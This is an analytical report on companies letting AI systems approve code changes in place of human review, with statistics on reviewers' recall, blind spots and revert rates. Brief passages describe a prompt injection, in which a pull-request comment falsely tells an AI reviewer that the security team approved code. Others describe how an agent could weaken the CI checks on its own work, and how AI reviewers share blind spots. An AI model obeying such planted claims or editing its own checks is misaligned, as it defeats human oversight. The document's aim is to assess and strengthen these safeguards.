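The same percentile threshold can carry a different level of risk at another company. At Amazon's Prime Video, about 5% of changes to production led to incidents serious enough for a formal report, according to *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026). That is roughly 30 times the 0.17% in Meta's 2023 data, although the two companies may define incidents differently. If a risk score worked equally well at both, with 11.5% of incidents coming from the safest half of changes, about one in 2,600 changes in that half would cause an incident at Meta, compared with one in 87 at Prime Video. A company would therefore do better to choose an acceptable incident rate first and then work out which percentile achieves it.

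The risk a percentile threshold allows can also change within one company. If agents start submitting riskier changes, the safest half will become riskier too, and the same proportion will still qualify for automatic approval.

PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning framework that began at Meta, has adopted a version of RADAR called GreenLight. In a set of working rules, PyTorch (2026) explained that the method depends on trust in the author, so GreenLight would approve changes only from maintainers who could already approve changes to the same files. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that the system was in use by November 2026.

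GreenLight extends automatic approval to open-source code, which people still review under Meta's own RADAR. However, PyTorch's rules from May required authors to read every line that an agent wrote for them, and barred unread AI-written code from the main repository. If maintainers follow those rules, the author still reads the code, and GreenLight replaces only the human reviewer. Changes made by Meta's bots can be merged without any person reading them.

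### A trial that could measure the value of review

Meta has run a randomised trial of human review, but on its riskiest changes. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta randomly divided 15,794 changes, drawn from the riskiest 5% over five weeks, into two groups. One group went through normal review. In the other, Meta's review tool added an expert reviewer to each change and warned authors who tried to land it without resolving the risk.

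Authors in the second group abandoned 13% more changes, and reviewers wrote 6% more comments. The share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold was 9.6% higher, while the time from submission to landing rose by only 0.45%. Authors may have made their code safer, or they may have changed it in ways that only lowered the score. Paraspatki and colleagues did not report reverts or incidents, which could have shown which explanation was right. At the 2023 incident rates, the normal-review group would have caused about 70 incidents, enough to detect only a large effect.

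The same design would work for low-risk changes. Each time RADAR was about to land a change without human review, it would randomly either land it as usual or send it to a person first. Both groups would go through the same tests, AI review and staged release. The reviewers should not know that RADAR had approved the change, since knowing might make them less careful. Researchers would count each change in its original group even if a reviewer persuaded the author to abandon it, because stopping bad changes is one purpose of review.

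Production incidents are probably too rare to be the main outcome in a trial of human review. If about 18 incidents came from RADAR's 331,720 landed changes, a trial would need roughly 860,000 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect if human review halved the incident rate. Collecting them would take nearly four months at RADAR's peak pace. Even at five minutes per change, the reviews would take more than 70,000 hours.

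Reverts are more common, so a trial that measured them would need far fewer changes. Meta does not publish the revert rate for RADAR's changes, but if it were 1%, about 35,000 changes in each group would be enough to detect a fall to 0.8%. Researchers could also follow the changed lines for six months and count later bug fixes, as Xia and Miller did. A third group with deferred review would show whether reading a change after it lands prevents any of those fixes.

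The estimate of 18 incidents also supports a better argument for RADAR than the published ratios do. If human review would have prevented half of them, people would have had to read about 36,000 changes to prevent each one, which would take about 3,000 hours at five minutes a change. That time might be worth spending to avoid a failure like Amazon's on 5 March, when it lost 6.3 million orders, but not to avoid a brief fault in an internal tool. Human review of Meta's safest changes could therefore prevent some incidents and still be a poor use of reviewers' time.

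## Companies where human approval has become the exception

At Meta, a change can skip human review only if it passes a series of filters for low risk. Some other companies skip human review by default and decide which changes still need it. The fullest account of this approach comes from Anthropic's Claude Code team, where Claude writes about 90% of the code.

### How a change reaches Claude Code's users

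The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, without a rise in reverts or incidents. Wang describes the aim as saving the time people spend on both reviewing code and repairing bad code. The team therefore tracks how many human approvals and comments each pull request gets and how long it waits for a person. If revert or incident rates rise, the team concludes that it has only moved the work from reviewing to repairing.

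The first checks happen before a pull request exists. Claude runs the tests, builds the program and runs a linter, which flags suspicious or badly formatted code. A second agent then reads the change without seeing the conversation in which the first agent wrote it. For example, the agent fixing the shop's spreadsheet might have assumed that the customer would collect any order with no delivery date. The second agent starts without that assumption and may question it.

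This stage depends on good tests. *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) recommends three kinds. End-to-end tests operate the whole product as a user would, for example by placing an order with no delivery date, downloading the spreadsheet and opening it. Property tests state a rule, such as that no order may disappear from the download, and generate thousands of inputs to try to break it. Differential tests run the old and new versions on the same inputs and report any difference, which suits rewrites that should not change behaviour. Osmani warns that flaky tests, which sometimes fail for no good reason, lead an agent to rerun them instead of fixing the code, and that slow tests lead it to test less often.

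Once the pull request is open, CI runs on several platforms and blocks the merge if anything fails. Agents look for bugs much as they do in the review tool that Anthropic sells, with a vote on each finding. A separate review checks for security problems. Any open finding from either review also blocks the merge, whereas findings from Anthropic's tool don't by default.

Reviews between agents can go on for a long time. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) reports that one pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code older than the change.

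The risk classifier then sets how many people must approve the change, and an agent's approval never counts as a person's. After the merge queue and the trial among Anthropic's employees, the change goes to users on the latest version of Claude Code and later to those on the stable version. The author and the on-call engineers watch for problems and can turn off the change's flag, merge a further fix or revert the change.

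No single layer has to catch everything, but extra layers help only if they miss different faults. Three reviewers who each miss 20% of faults would together miss 0.8% if their misses were independent, and 20% if they missed the same ones. Every automated reviewer in the process is Claude, as paddo points out, so the real figure probably lies between those extremes. Tests and staged release are more likely to catch what Claude overlooks, because they show what the program does when it runs.

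### Giving up human review file by file

In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Willison (2026) asked Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar whether a person reviews every line of code. Wu said reducing human review had taken more than six months. At first, people reviewed everything. The team then identified files where the automated reviewer caught "100% of the issues" and stopped requiring a person to review changes to them.

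That 100% is stronger evidence the more issues it is based on. If people had found 30 issues in a group of files and the software reviewer had caught all 30, it could still be missing up to about 10% of such issues (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). The comparison also leaves out any fault that both the people and the software missed. Once people stop reviewing those files, the team can no longer make the comparison unless someone reads a random sample of the changes.

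Incidents then become the main source of corrections. After each one, the team finds the pull requests that caused it, works out how the automated reviewer could have caught them, and adds them to an eval set (test cases with known answers). The team runs this set before it adopts a new model. This guards against repeating old mistakes, but it doesn't test the reviewer on kinds of faults that have never caused an incident.

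Some code still needs its owner's approval. Wu and Shihipar named the core of Claude Code and the system prompt, the instructions that shape the agent's behaviour. According to paddo, a person must also approve changes to billing, the CI files and the auto-updater. A bad edit to the CI files could switch off a check for every later change, and a broken auto-updater could leave users with a faulty version and no way to receive the fix.

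### Twice the merges and a lower share of reverts

From June to September 2026, the team's merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%. The total number of reverts could have risen or fallen, because both published figures are only lower bounds. For example, if the team merged 1,000 pull requests in June and reverted 2% of them, it made 20 reverts. With exactly twice as many merges and a 40% lower share, it would have made 24 in September. The share would have to halve to keep the number of reverts level while merges doubled.

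The team judges itself by the share of changes it reverts, which fell. But that share would also fall, even if the code were no better, if engineers more often turned off a feature flag or merged another fix instead of reverting. The headline result also gives no figure for incidents, the other measure the team uses as a safeguard.

The models and Claude Code's system prompt also changed during those months. Better models may have written code that needed fewer reverts, whoever reviewed it. By early July the team was using Anthropic's new Fable model, which Wu called a "step change improvement". Fable and the older Opus 4.8 had let the team cut the system prompt by 80%. By late September, paddo was writing about another model, Opus 5.5.

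The mix of changes may also have shifted toward simpler ones. By July, Claude Tag, an agent that works from the team's Slack conversations, was landing 65% of the team's product pull requests. Wu said it could watch for bug reports and propose fixes unprompted, while Claude Code remained the better choice for the most complex tasks. Suppose the original 1,000 changes kept their 2% revert rate and Claude Tag added 1,000 simple ones with a rate of 0.4%. The team would again revert 24 of 2,000 changes, and the overall revert rate would fall by 40%, from 2% to 1.2%, although neither kind of change had become safer.

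The result is therefore good evidence that a team can double its output with little human approval and without a surge in reverts. It can't show how many faults a second person would have caught, or whether the code is becoming harder to maintain, which would take more than four months to appear.

### Intercom's revert rates

Intercom, which makes customer-service software, reports in *AI is approving our pull requests* that agents drive more than 93% of the pull requests in its two main codebases and that more than 19% merge with no human reviewer. Separate agents check, among other things, whether the description is clear, whether the code matches it, and whether the logic is correct. They refuse to approve large changes, so authors have to split them up.

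During testing, the system flagged a one-line change to some text. Intercom's engineers assumed this was a false alarm, then found that the new wording contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the code. A person reading only the changed line would probably have approved it.

Intercom says that AI approval is five times faster than human review. The saving comes before the merge, since an average change takes only 12 minutes to go from there to production. The company also reports much lower revert rates:

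| Part of the product | AI-written changes reverted | Human-written changes reverted |
|---|---|---|
| Backend (runs on Intercom's servers) | 0.53% | 5.39% |
| Frontend (runs in the user's browser) | 0.22% | 2.00% |

Intercom attributes these figures to its automated pipeline, but they group changes by who wrote them, not by who approved them. If agents drove 93% of pull requests and software approved 19%, then at least 74% were agents' changes that people approved. That is about four fifths of the agents' changes, so the low revert rates mostly describe AI-written code that a person had approved. The few changes people still wrote may also have been unusually difficult or urgent.

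Intercom tested automatic approval directly in a pilot of about 100 changes and reverted none of them. But at the 0.53% revert rate for AI-written backend code, a team would have a 59% chance of seeing no reverts in 100 changes. A pilot of this size could reveal a very large rise in faults but could easily miss a moderate one.

The most useful figure is downtime from faulty code changes, which fell by 35% over nine months while deployments doubled, so downtime per deployment fell by about two thirds. The figure also includes changes that people approved, and quicker recovery would reduce downtime even if just as many faults got through.

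Intercom adds that people had approved every product change that caused a past outage. Reviewers therefore miss some faults, but the outages don't show how many they stopped, because at a company where people approve every change, someone has approved any faulty change that reaches users.

Bates, in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, reports that AI approves more than 60% of pull requests at Customer.io, which sells tools for sending messages to customers, with no production incidents after 500 approvals. The median time to merge was 3.5 hours before AI approvals began, and is 33 minutes for the changes AI approves. High-risk changes that go to people take about a day.

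As with Meta's runbooks, 500 changes without an incident are consistent with a true incident rate of up to about 0.6%, and these were changes the system had classified as safe. The gain in speed is also smaller than it looks. If the medians are treated as averages and the remaining 40% of changes all took 24 hours, the average wait would have risen to about 10 hours. It would still be about 3.5 hours if "a day" means eight working hours.

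### Risk by file at Mirage

Mirage's *10x Faster Change Management. Compliance Included* sets out the company's change management rules in enough detail for another company to copy them. Mirage, a software company, has to satisfy auditors under SOC 2, a customer data protection standard that requires an approval process for changes. It used to have an engineer approve every pull request.

Mirage now keeps a list of high-risk files, which covers infrastructure, login tokens, customer encryption, database migrations (changes to how a database stores its records), outside software packages and the CI workflows. If a pull request touches any of these files, someone other than its author must approve the entire pull request. The list itself is also covered, so nobody can loosen the rules without a person's approval.

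For everything else, Claude's approval is enough. Its review has to end in a clear recommendation to approve, and the system treats anything ambiguous as a request for changes. Each week, a person reads every change that merged on Claude's approval. People at Mirage therefore still review low-risk changes, but only after they merge, although the company announced the policy on the forum Hacker News under the title "We don't require human review on most PRs anymore". The weekly reading could also show how often people find faults in changes that Claude approved, which Intercom's and Customer.io's results don't include.

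A file list is easy to audit, but where a change is made is only a rough guide to its danger. Bates describes a background job at Customer.io that needed three facts about each user. The developer sent an outside service an existing data object that also contained names and email addresses. The service stored everything it received, and the tests passed. A list like Mirage's could easily class such a job as low-risk, leaving the AI reviewer as the only check before the merge. Customer.io's system traced where the data went and sent the change to a person.

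The four teams choose changes for automatic approval in different ways:

| Team | Changes that software can approve | Changes that go to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Those in the classifier's lowest tier | The product's core, system prompt, billing, auto-updater and CI files |
| Intercom | Small ones that pass its agents' checks | Any for which an engineer requests a person |
| Customer.io | Those with enough evidence of safety for their complexity and risk | Architectural, infrastructure and breaking changes |
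| Mirage | Those that touch no file on the high-risk list | Those that touch a listed file |

### Claude Ship

In November 2026, Anthropic began selling Claude Ship, which reviews and repairs pull requests on GitHub and can approve them. Smith (2026) describes it in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* as an attempt to shorten the queue of pull requests waiting for review.

The product has three agents. One looks for bugs. A second, PR Steward, works on review comments, failed checks and conflicts with other people's changes, but leaves approval and merging to the team. The third, Claude Approvals, applies a policy that the customer writes as a file in the repository. According to Anthropic's *Claude Ship*, the policy can sort changes by more than their location, set how many people must approve each change, and specify whether the author counts as an approver. PR Steward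 and Claude Approvals are in beta.

Developers can also run `/ship`, a command that commits their work, opens a pull request, reviews it, fixes the problems it classifies as real and watches the pull request for up to seven days. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) notes that the command won't commit pending changes to files that appear to contain secrets or that set rules for agents and CI. A developer has to commit those changes by hand, which makes it harder for an agent to weaken the checks on its own work.

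Anthropic advises customers to start Claude Approvals in observe mode, in which it posts decisions without approving anything, and to enforce its decisions once they match the reviewers'. Agreement is a weak test if reviewers approve nearly everything. If they approve 95% of changes, an agent that approved every change would agree with them 95% of the time and catch none of the changes they rejected. A customer would learn more by counting how many of the rejected changes the agent would have approved.

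Kobie (2026), in *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*, reports Anthropic's warning that Claude Ship may "miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues". The engineering director at TELUS, a customer Anthropic quotes in its advertising, says TELUS keeps a human in the loop.

Anthropic has a direct commercial interest in the case against routine human review because it sells the agent that writes the code, the agents that review and repair it, and now the one that approves it. Its documentation from March, quoted in Nichol (2026), gave an average price of $15 to $25 per review, depending on how much text the model processes. At $20, a review costs as much as 12 minutes of a developer's time at $100 an hour, so customers could save money too. But Anthropic earns more as agents produce more changes, and its account of the Claude Code team also advertises the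 product.

### Faults that a revert can't undo

Quick rollback and staged release can replace some human review because they reduce the harm from each fault. Suppose an online shop takes 10,000 orders an hour and a faulty change makes one order in ten fail. If every customer gets the change and the team takes two hours to notice and revert it, the shop loses 2,000 orders. If only 1% of customers get it at first, and the team takes six hours because fewer people complain, the shop loses 60. A reviewer who catches the fault before a staged release therefore saves 60 orders instead of 2,000, which may not justify the time spent on review.

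The four companies rely on this reasoning to different degrees. The Claude Code team has the most complete set of safeguards, with extensive tests, flags and several stages of release. Intercom stresses small changes and expects engineers to watch their changes go live and be ready to roll them back. Customer.io treats tests, flags and rollback plans as evidence for approval. Under Mirage's policy, a person also reads the change within a week.

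Staged release works only if a fault appears while few people have the new version. If the shop's fault affected one order in 10,000, the 1% of customers in the first stage would encounter it about once every 100 hours, and the team would probably have released the change to everyone by then. Faults in code that seldom runs can stay hidden longer. For example, a backup may fail to save some files for months before anyone tries to restore them. The data-backup company Rewind also lets AI approve changes, and its *Review is the bottleneck now* describes separate specialist AI reviewers for backup correctness, database migrations and infrastructure.

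Some harm also remains after the team removes the faulty code. Reverting a migration that deleted a column of customer addresses doesn't bring the addresses back. If Customer.io had merged the background job, a revert would have stopped further leaks, but the outside service would still have held the names and email addresses it had already received.

Other software is hard to replace once people are using it. Smart contracts are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money, and developers can rarely or never change them after release. Sigma Prime, a company that audits such code, says that language models still miss about 20% of critical bugs and that looking for these takes about 60% of an audit. The company sells audits, so it has an interest in these estimates, but its customers do need to find faults before release. Firmware is similarly hard to update in devices that rarely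 connect to the internet.

Even where a team can roll back a change, it may have nobody to try the change on first. Anthropic's employees use Claude Code every day and complain when it breaks, but a company that writes software for dialysis clinics can't test it on its own staff in the same way. A product with 12 customers has too few to release a change to 1% of them first.

Osmani observes in *Agentic Code Review* that a developer with a side project and a team maintaining a ten-year-old enterprise system share almost no constraints. Old business systems often have few automated tests. If the system's behaviour is also mostly undocumented, an AI reviewer has little to check a change against. A colleague who remembers why the system rounds invoices down may be the only one who can tell that a tidy-looking fix is wrong.

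## Whether automated reviewers can replace human ones

Companies that let software approve changes mostly defend the policy by citing their own revert and incident rates. Monperrus, a researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, argues more generally that agents now review code so well that requiring a person to read every change is wasteful.

### The argument for ending mandatory review

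One of the argument's three premises is that agents can serve every goal of review faster and more cheaply than people. Monperrus lists four goals: finding defects, enforcing style and standards, passing on knowledge, and keeping the team aware of changes. A person reads the changed lines, while an agent can also read the full files, the tests, the history of each function and the documentation. It can then fix any problems it finds and rerun the tests. It can pass on knowledge by writing explanations and updating the documentation whenever a change merges.

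Another premise is that people add little by reading agents' code. Agents can write hundreds of plausible lines that contain subtle errors, and reviewers approve the code because it looks right and passes the tests. Reviewers also can't keep up as agents write faster, so the queue grows and they hurry more.

The last premise is that mandatory human review is no longer worth the time it takes. People still need as long to read a change as before, but as agents catch more faults, fewer are left for people to find.

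Monperrus concludes that an agent's approval is enough for most bug fixes, small features, dependency updates and refactoring. People would still approve high-risk changes, new architectural choices, and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable. They would also step in when a reviewing agent reported uncertainty.

These exceptions conflict with the strongest version of the second premise. If people can't find faults in agents' code, their approval of a high-risk change records who approved it but doesn't make it safer. The exceptions make sense only if people do find faults when they have time to read carefully, in which case the problem is mainly their workload.

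The paper contains no new experiment, and much of its evidence is indirect or old. It relies partly on SWE-bench scores, which measure how well agents fix issues rather than how well they find faults in a finished change. The scores also overstate how well agents fix issues, since the maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. The studies it cites on automated code review date from 2022 to 2024. For the claim that reviews of agents' code become rubber stamps, it cites a Microsoft paper by Czerwonka and colleagues from 2015, long before coding agents. Newer evidence tests each premise better.

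### Precision and recall

Engineers at Anthropic marked fewer than 1% of the findings from the company's review tool as incorrect. This figure covers false alarms but not the problems the tool missed. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), a comparison of language models as code reviewers, defines the standard measures for both kinds of error. Precision is the share of a reviewer's findings that match real problems. Recall is the share of real problems that the reviewer finds, which Fagan measured in the 1970s as a detection rate.

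Suppose a pull request for the online shop contains ten faults. One AI reviewer posts two findings, both correct, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 20%. A second posts 12 findings, eight of them correct, so its precision is 67% and its recall is 80%. Developers would complain more about the second reviewer, although it misses two faults and the first misses eight.

Anthropic's figure resembles precision, so it is compatible with any level of recall. It may also overstate the tool's precision, because false alarms that engineers ignore without marking aren't counted. Pull requests of more than 1,000 lines received 7.5 findings on average, which gave engineers many findings they could ignore. The share of pull requests with substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, but this measures only how often reviewers had something to say. Anthropic's tool found something in 31% of pull requests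 under 50 lines. The other 69% may have had no faults, or the tool may have missed them.

Anthropic describes a case in which an AI reviewer flagged a routine-looking one-line change as critical because it would have broken a service's authentication. The engineer said afterwards that they would not have noticed the problem. This is good evidence that an AI reviewer can find a fault that a person would miss, but one case isn't enough to tell how often that happens.

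Designers of review tools usually have to trade catching more faults against raising fewer false alarms. The cheapest tier of GitHub's Copilot reviewer runs four AI reviewers on each change and posts a comment only if enough of them flag the same issue (Pogorelec, 2026, *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change*). This vote removes many false alarms but also some correct warnings. For example, if each reviewer independently has a 40% chance of spotting a certain fault, at least one will spot it 87% of the time. If a comment requires two votes, the tool will report the fault only 52% of the time.

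### How many faults automated reviewers miss

GitHub has published estimates of recall for its own product. It tests reviewers on a benchmark that Zhou and Carderera de Diego (2026), in *ReviewBench*, describe as drawing its list of known problems from several sources. GitHub also ran live experiments on 1.4 million pull requests for the two cheaper tiers and 30,000 internal reviews for the most expensive one. Pogorelec gives the results:

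| Copilot tier | Reviewers | Estimated share of issues caught | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | Four, with a vote | 57% | $0.19 | about 4 minutes |
| Balanced | Three, plus one that checks their findings | 61% | $1.18 | about 4 minutes |
| Max | Eight across three models, plus one that checks and combines their findings | 67% | $7.90 | 12 minutes |

Max costs about 40 times as much as Lite and still misses a third of the known issues. Balanced has the highest precision, with 75% of its comments pointing to real issues. The true recall of all three is probably lower than estimated, because nobody has a complete list of the faults in a real pull request, and faults that no person or tool has noticed aren't counted as missed.

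Results also depend heavily on who runs the test. DeepSource's *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins* reports that the review tool Greptile scored 82% in its own benchmark and 45% when someone else tested it on the same repositories. DeepSource is a vendor too, but this gap is a good reason not to compare percentages from different companies' benchmarks.

Tests by outside researchers have produced lower figures. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), review tools found about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised in real pull requests. In *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026), eight models given the changed lines without the surrounding code found only 15% to 31% of such issues. The benchmark can't support Kumar's conclusion that AI review remains far below human experts, because it uses human reviewers' comments as the answer key. The humans therefore get a perfect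 score by definition, and a tool gets no credit for finding a fault they missed. Many human comments also express preferences or draw on knowledge that isn't in the code.

*OpenCodeReview* (2026) shows how differently tools can balance finding issues with avoiding false alarms. On one benchmark, Claude Code with two of the models tested found 23% to 29% of the listed issues, but only 7% to 8% of its comments matched one. OpenAI's Codex found 5% of the issues, and 28% of its comments matched one. The makers of a competing tool ran this test, which counted correct comments about unlisted problems as wrong.

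Catching faults that tests missed is a harder task for a reviewer, and closer to what a merge gate needs. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined this using 90 patches that agents had written for Django, a Python web framework, all of which had passed SWE-bench's tests. The researchers ran stricter tests and checked each result against the official fix, then classed 55 patches as wrong and 35 as correct. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each reviewed every patch at three levels of effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. The models could read the repository and write and run their own tests, but could not look up the official fix.

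Even at high effort, Opus accepted 45% of the wrong patches, Sonnet 49% and Haiku 51%. At low effort, they accepted 65% to 78%. False alarms were much rarer, at 27 of the 315 reviews of correct patches, or about 9%.

By the researchers' count, the stricter tests reject 16.7% of the Django patches that pass the original ones, so a team with 1,000 such patches would have 167 wrong ones. A reviewer that accepted 45% of the wrong patches and rejected 9% of the correct ones would approve 75 wrong patches and 758 correct ones. That would nearly halve the share of wrong patches for about nine cents a review, the average price of Opus in the experiment. But if the team relied on this reviewer alone, 9% of the patches it merged would still be wrong. Nearly half of the reviewer's rejections (75 of 167) would also be mistakes, because correct patches are so much more common than wrong ones.

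The 45% may overstate how many real faults the models missed. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original issue may not require the behaviour that the failing test checks, so a careful reviewer could reasonably accept them. When Shen and colleagues left those patches out, they could no longer show that more effort led to fewer wrong approvals. They didn't give the patches to human reviewers, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose agent software puts every change through this kind of review.

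Whether an automated reviewer catches a bug also depends on the kind of bug. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested this by planting one bug in each of a handful of short Python functions. Claude found all five textbook errors, such as a wrong leap-year rule, in every run. Other bugs broke a convention that a reader couldn't infer from the code. For example, one function required aircraft maintenance only after the plane had passed its limits for both hours and flight cycles, when passing either limit should have been enough. Detection rates for these bugs ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and how obscure the convention was. The samples are tiny, but the pattern makes sense, because a reviewer, human or automated, with no written specification and no experience of the field has nothing to compare the code with.

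### Reviewers that share blind spots

If one AI reviewer misses too much, a team can add another. As with the Claude Code team's layers of checks, the benefit depends on whether the two miss the same faults. If each misses 20% of faults, both will miss 4% (0.2 × 0.2) if their errors are independent, but still 20% if they miss the same ones.

The misses of two real reviewers fall somewhere between independent and identical. If each reviewer misses a share *m* of the faults and the correlation between their misses is *r*, the share that both miss is *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*). With *m* at 20% and *r* at 0.5, that comes to 12%.

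A person can therefore be a useful second reviewer without being a very good one. If an AI reviewer misses 20% of faults, adding a person who misses 60%, but whose misses are unrelated to the AI's, reduces the share that gets past both to 12% (0.2 × 0.6). Adding a second AI reviewer that also misses 20%, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's, gives the same result. People's errors are not fully independent of a model's, since some faults are hard for anyone to see. But comparing only the accuracy of people and agents leaves out the faults that each catches and the other misses.

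Monperrus acknowledges that models from the same family may share blind spots, and proposes that several agents, possibly based on different models, should all have to agree before a change merges. Under that rule a single objection blocks the merge, so the group catches every fault that any member catches, but any member's false alarm also blocks a merge. Copilot's Lite tier instead uses agreement to decide which warnings to post. Two independent reviewers who each catch 80% of faults would block 96% under Monperrus's rule, but would post only 64% if both had to report a fault.

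LeadDev, a publisher for engineering leaders, surveyed 377 engineers and managers in the United States and Europe, with sponsorship from CodeRabbit. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those same agents wrote.

The 47% figure does not show that automated review has replaced human review. In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges. If the same people answered both questions, at least 29% of them work where both kinds of review happen. The question about automated review also covers arrangements with quite different risks. An agent might check its code in the same conversation where it wrote it, or a new session of the same model might review the change without seeing that conversation.

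### Fresh sessions and different models

The easier remedy is to review the code in a new session, separate from the one in which it was written. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites Tsui's finding that language models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when they appeared to come from someone else. A new session should help because it presents the code as someone else's work. It also keeps the writer's assumptions out of the review.

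The measured benefit of reviewing code in a fresh session is small so far. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 code modules, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6% on F1, which combines precision and recall, and reviews in the original session scored 27.1%, a difference that was not significant. Song had earlier reported a clear advantage for fresh sessions, but that result came from a single run.

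Using a different model for one of the two reviews helped more. Two fresh reviews by the original model found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. Reviews by the same model also overlapped more. Of the errors found by at least one of two reviews, both reviews caught 52.2% when they came from the same model and 37% to 46% when they came from different models.

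If the 52.2% overlap applies to the pairs that found 42.7% of the errors, each single review found about a third. Two independent reviews at that rate would have found about 54%, so the reviewers' tendency to miss the same errors lowered the pair's detection rate by around 11 percentage points.

The mixed pair may have done better partly because GPT-5.4 is the better reviewer, since the pair did not significantly outperform two reviews by GPT-5.4. A smaller model from another company, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was no better than the original model reviewing its own work. Only ten of the 30 items were code, and on those a fresh session of the original model did better than the other models. Song also cites an analysis by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and larger, more accurate models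 had more strongly correlated errors. Using a second company's model may therefore help less as models improve.

GitHub's results suggest a modest gain too. Pogorelec reports that, with a budget of $3 per review, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of the critical bugs in 219 pull requests, while the best single-model setup caught 61.3%. The pair therefore missed about one-eighth fewer bugs. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot CLI gets a second-opinion feature built on cross-model review* describes Rubber Duck, an experimental GitHub reviewer that gives a second opinion earlier in the process, using a model from a different family than the one doing the work.

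The effect looks much larger in the logs of one developer, paddo, who counted 51 reviews in which another company's model checked a change that Claude had already reviewed. Of these reviews, 29 found a serious bug, though they covered only about ten different changes. The bugs included a refund that the program counted twice after a payment timeout and a flaw that let one user read another's files. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong. Claude judged which findings were right, some code changed between the two reviews, and a single large pull request accounted for 12 of the 29. The logs also include no comparable second review by Claude, which might have found some of the same bugs. Still, paddo's separate tests suggest that some misses are specific to one model. On one task, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while a Gemini model passed them every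 time.

*Autonomous Code Review* (2026) reports a small experiment that found no benefit from automated review. A model from a different provider reviewed patches for 12 past issues, and the model that wrote them then decided what to change. In the 40 runs that finished, review never changed whether a patch passed the hidden tests. But the experiment could have missed a real effect. If review changed the result for one issue in ten, a sample of 12 would still show no change 28% of the time.

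Neither remedy protects against a change whose author wants to fool the reviewer. A pull request can contain a comment telling an AI reviewer that the security team has already approved a function, and the reviewer may treat the claim as true. Monperrus concedes that no defence fully solves this problem. Yet the paper recommends agent review to open-source projects, which receive many changes from strangers, and the exceptions don't mention such changes.

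For routine changes, then, agents can plausibly do a reviewer's job of finding faults. AI reviewers find textbook errors reliably and cheaply, and they read every change. The company that He and colleagues studied replaced much of its human review with automated review and saw no rise in its share of reverts. Agents can't yet do this job for risky changes, because the best AI reviewers still miss around a third of known critical bugs and approve many wrong patches that have passed their tests. This evidence covers only faults, and review also keeps a team informed. An agent can write a summary of every change, but the summaries only inform the team if people read them.

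### How well people read agents' code

The best test of human reviewers would give them a mix of agents' changes, some with known faults, and count how many faults they caught at different review speeds. None of the sources cited here reports such an experiment. The available evidence comes from surveys, review records and studies of human-written code.

In LeadDev's survey, only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Most (58%) said they grasp the intent of AI-generated changes but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. In the same survey, 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the wider system and how far a failure would spread. Kerner also quotes Harjot Gill, the head of CodeRabbit, who says people skim because pull requests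 have become too large to read line by line.

CodeRabbit sells AI review, so it gains if companies doubt their human reviewers. More importantly, reviewers' confidence doesn't measure their accuracy. A reviewer who admits to missing some details may catch more faults than one who feels sure. The survey also doesn't show how many reviewers were very confident about their colleagues' code before coding agents came into use. In the 2013 Microsoft study, reviewers already struggled to understand changes to unfamiliar files.

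Records of real reviews give mixed evidence on whether people rubber-stamp agents' changes. The reviewers whom Yu and colleagues followed approved more agent changes and commented less as they gained experience, which is consistent with rubber-stamping. But Rahman and colleagues cite Zhong and colleagues, who analyzed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. Rubber-stamping would be unlikely to produce more rounds. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers found more to object to, or that agents needed more attempts to fix the same problems.

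People can find problems in agents' code when they have the time. The maintainers whom METR paid by the hour rejected many patches that had passed the tests, sometimes because the patch did not do what the issue required. This is evidence that human review can provide real assurance, but it is weak evidence about how well a developer with 30 pull requests waiting would review them.

Monperrus also argues that human review was an independent check because people wrote the code, and that it is no longer independent when an agent writes the code. The opposite seems more likely, because a person and a model learn to program in very different ways, so a person should share fewer of an agent's blind spots than another agent does. People lose that advantage if they judge a change mainly by the agent's own description and tests.

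The claim that people can't keep pace is much easier to support. Anthropic's engineers and agents land more than 30,000 changes a day in the company's main codebase. If each had 66 lines, the median for AI-written pull requests at the company He and colleagues studied, reviewing one day's changes at Fagan's pace of 150 lines an hour would take 13,200 hours, or 1,650 people working eight hours each. Reading ten times as fast would still take 165 people, and they would miss more problems.

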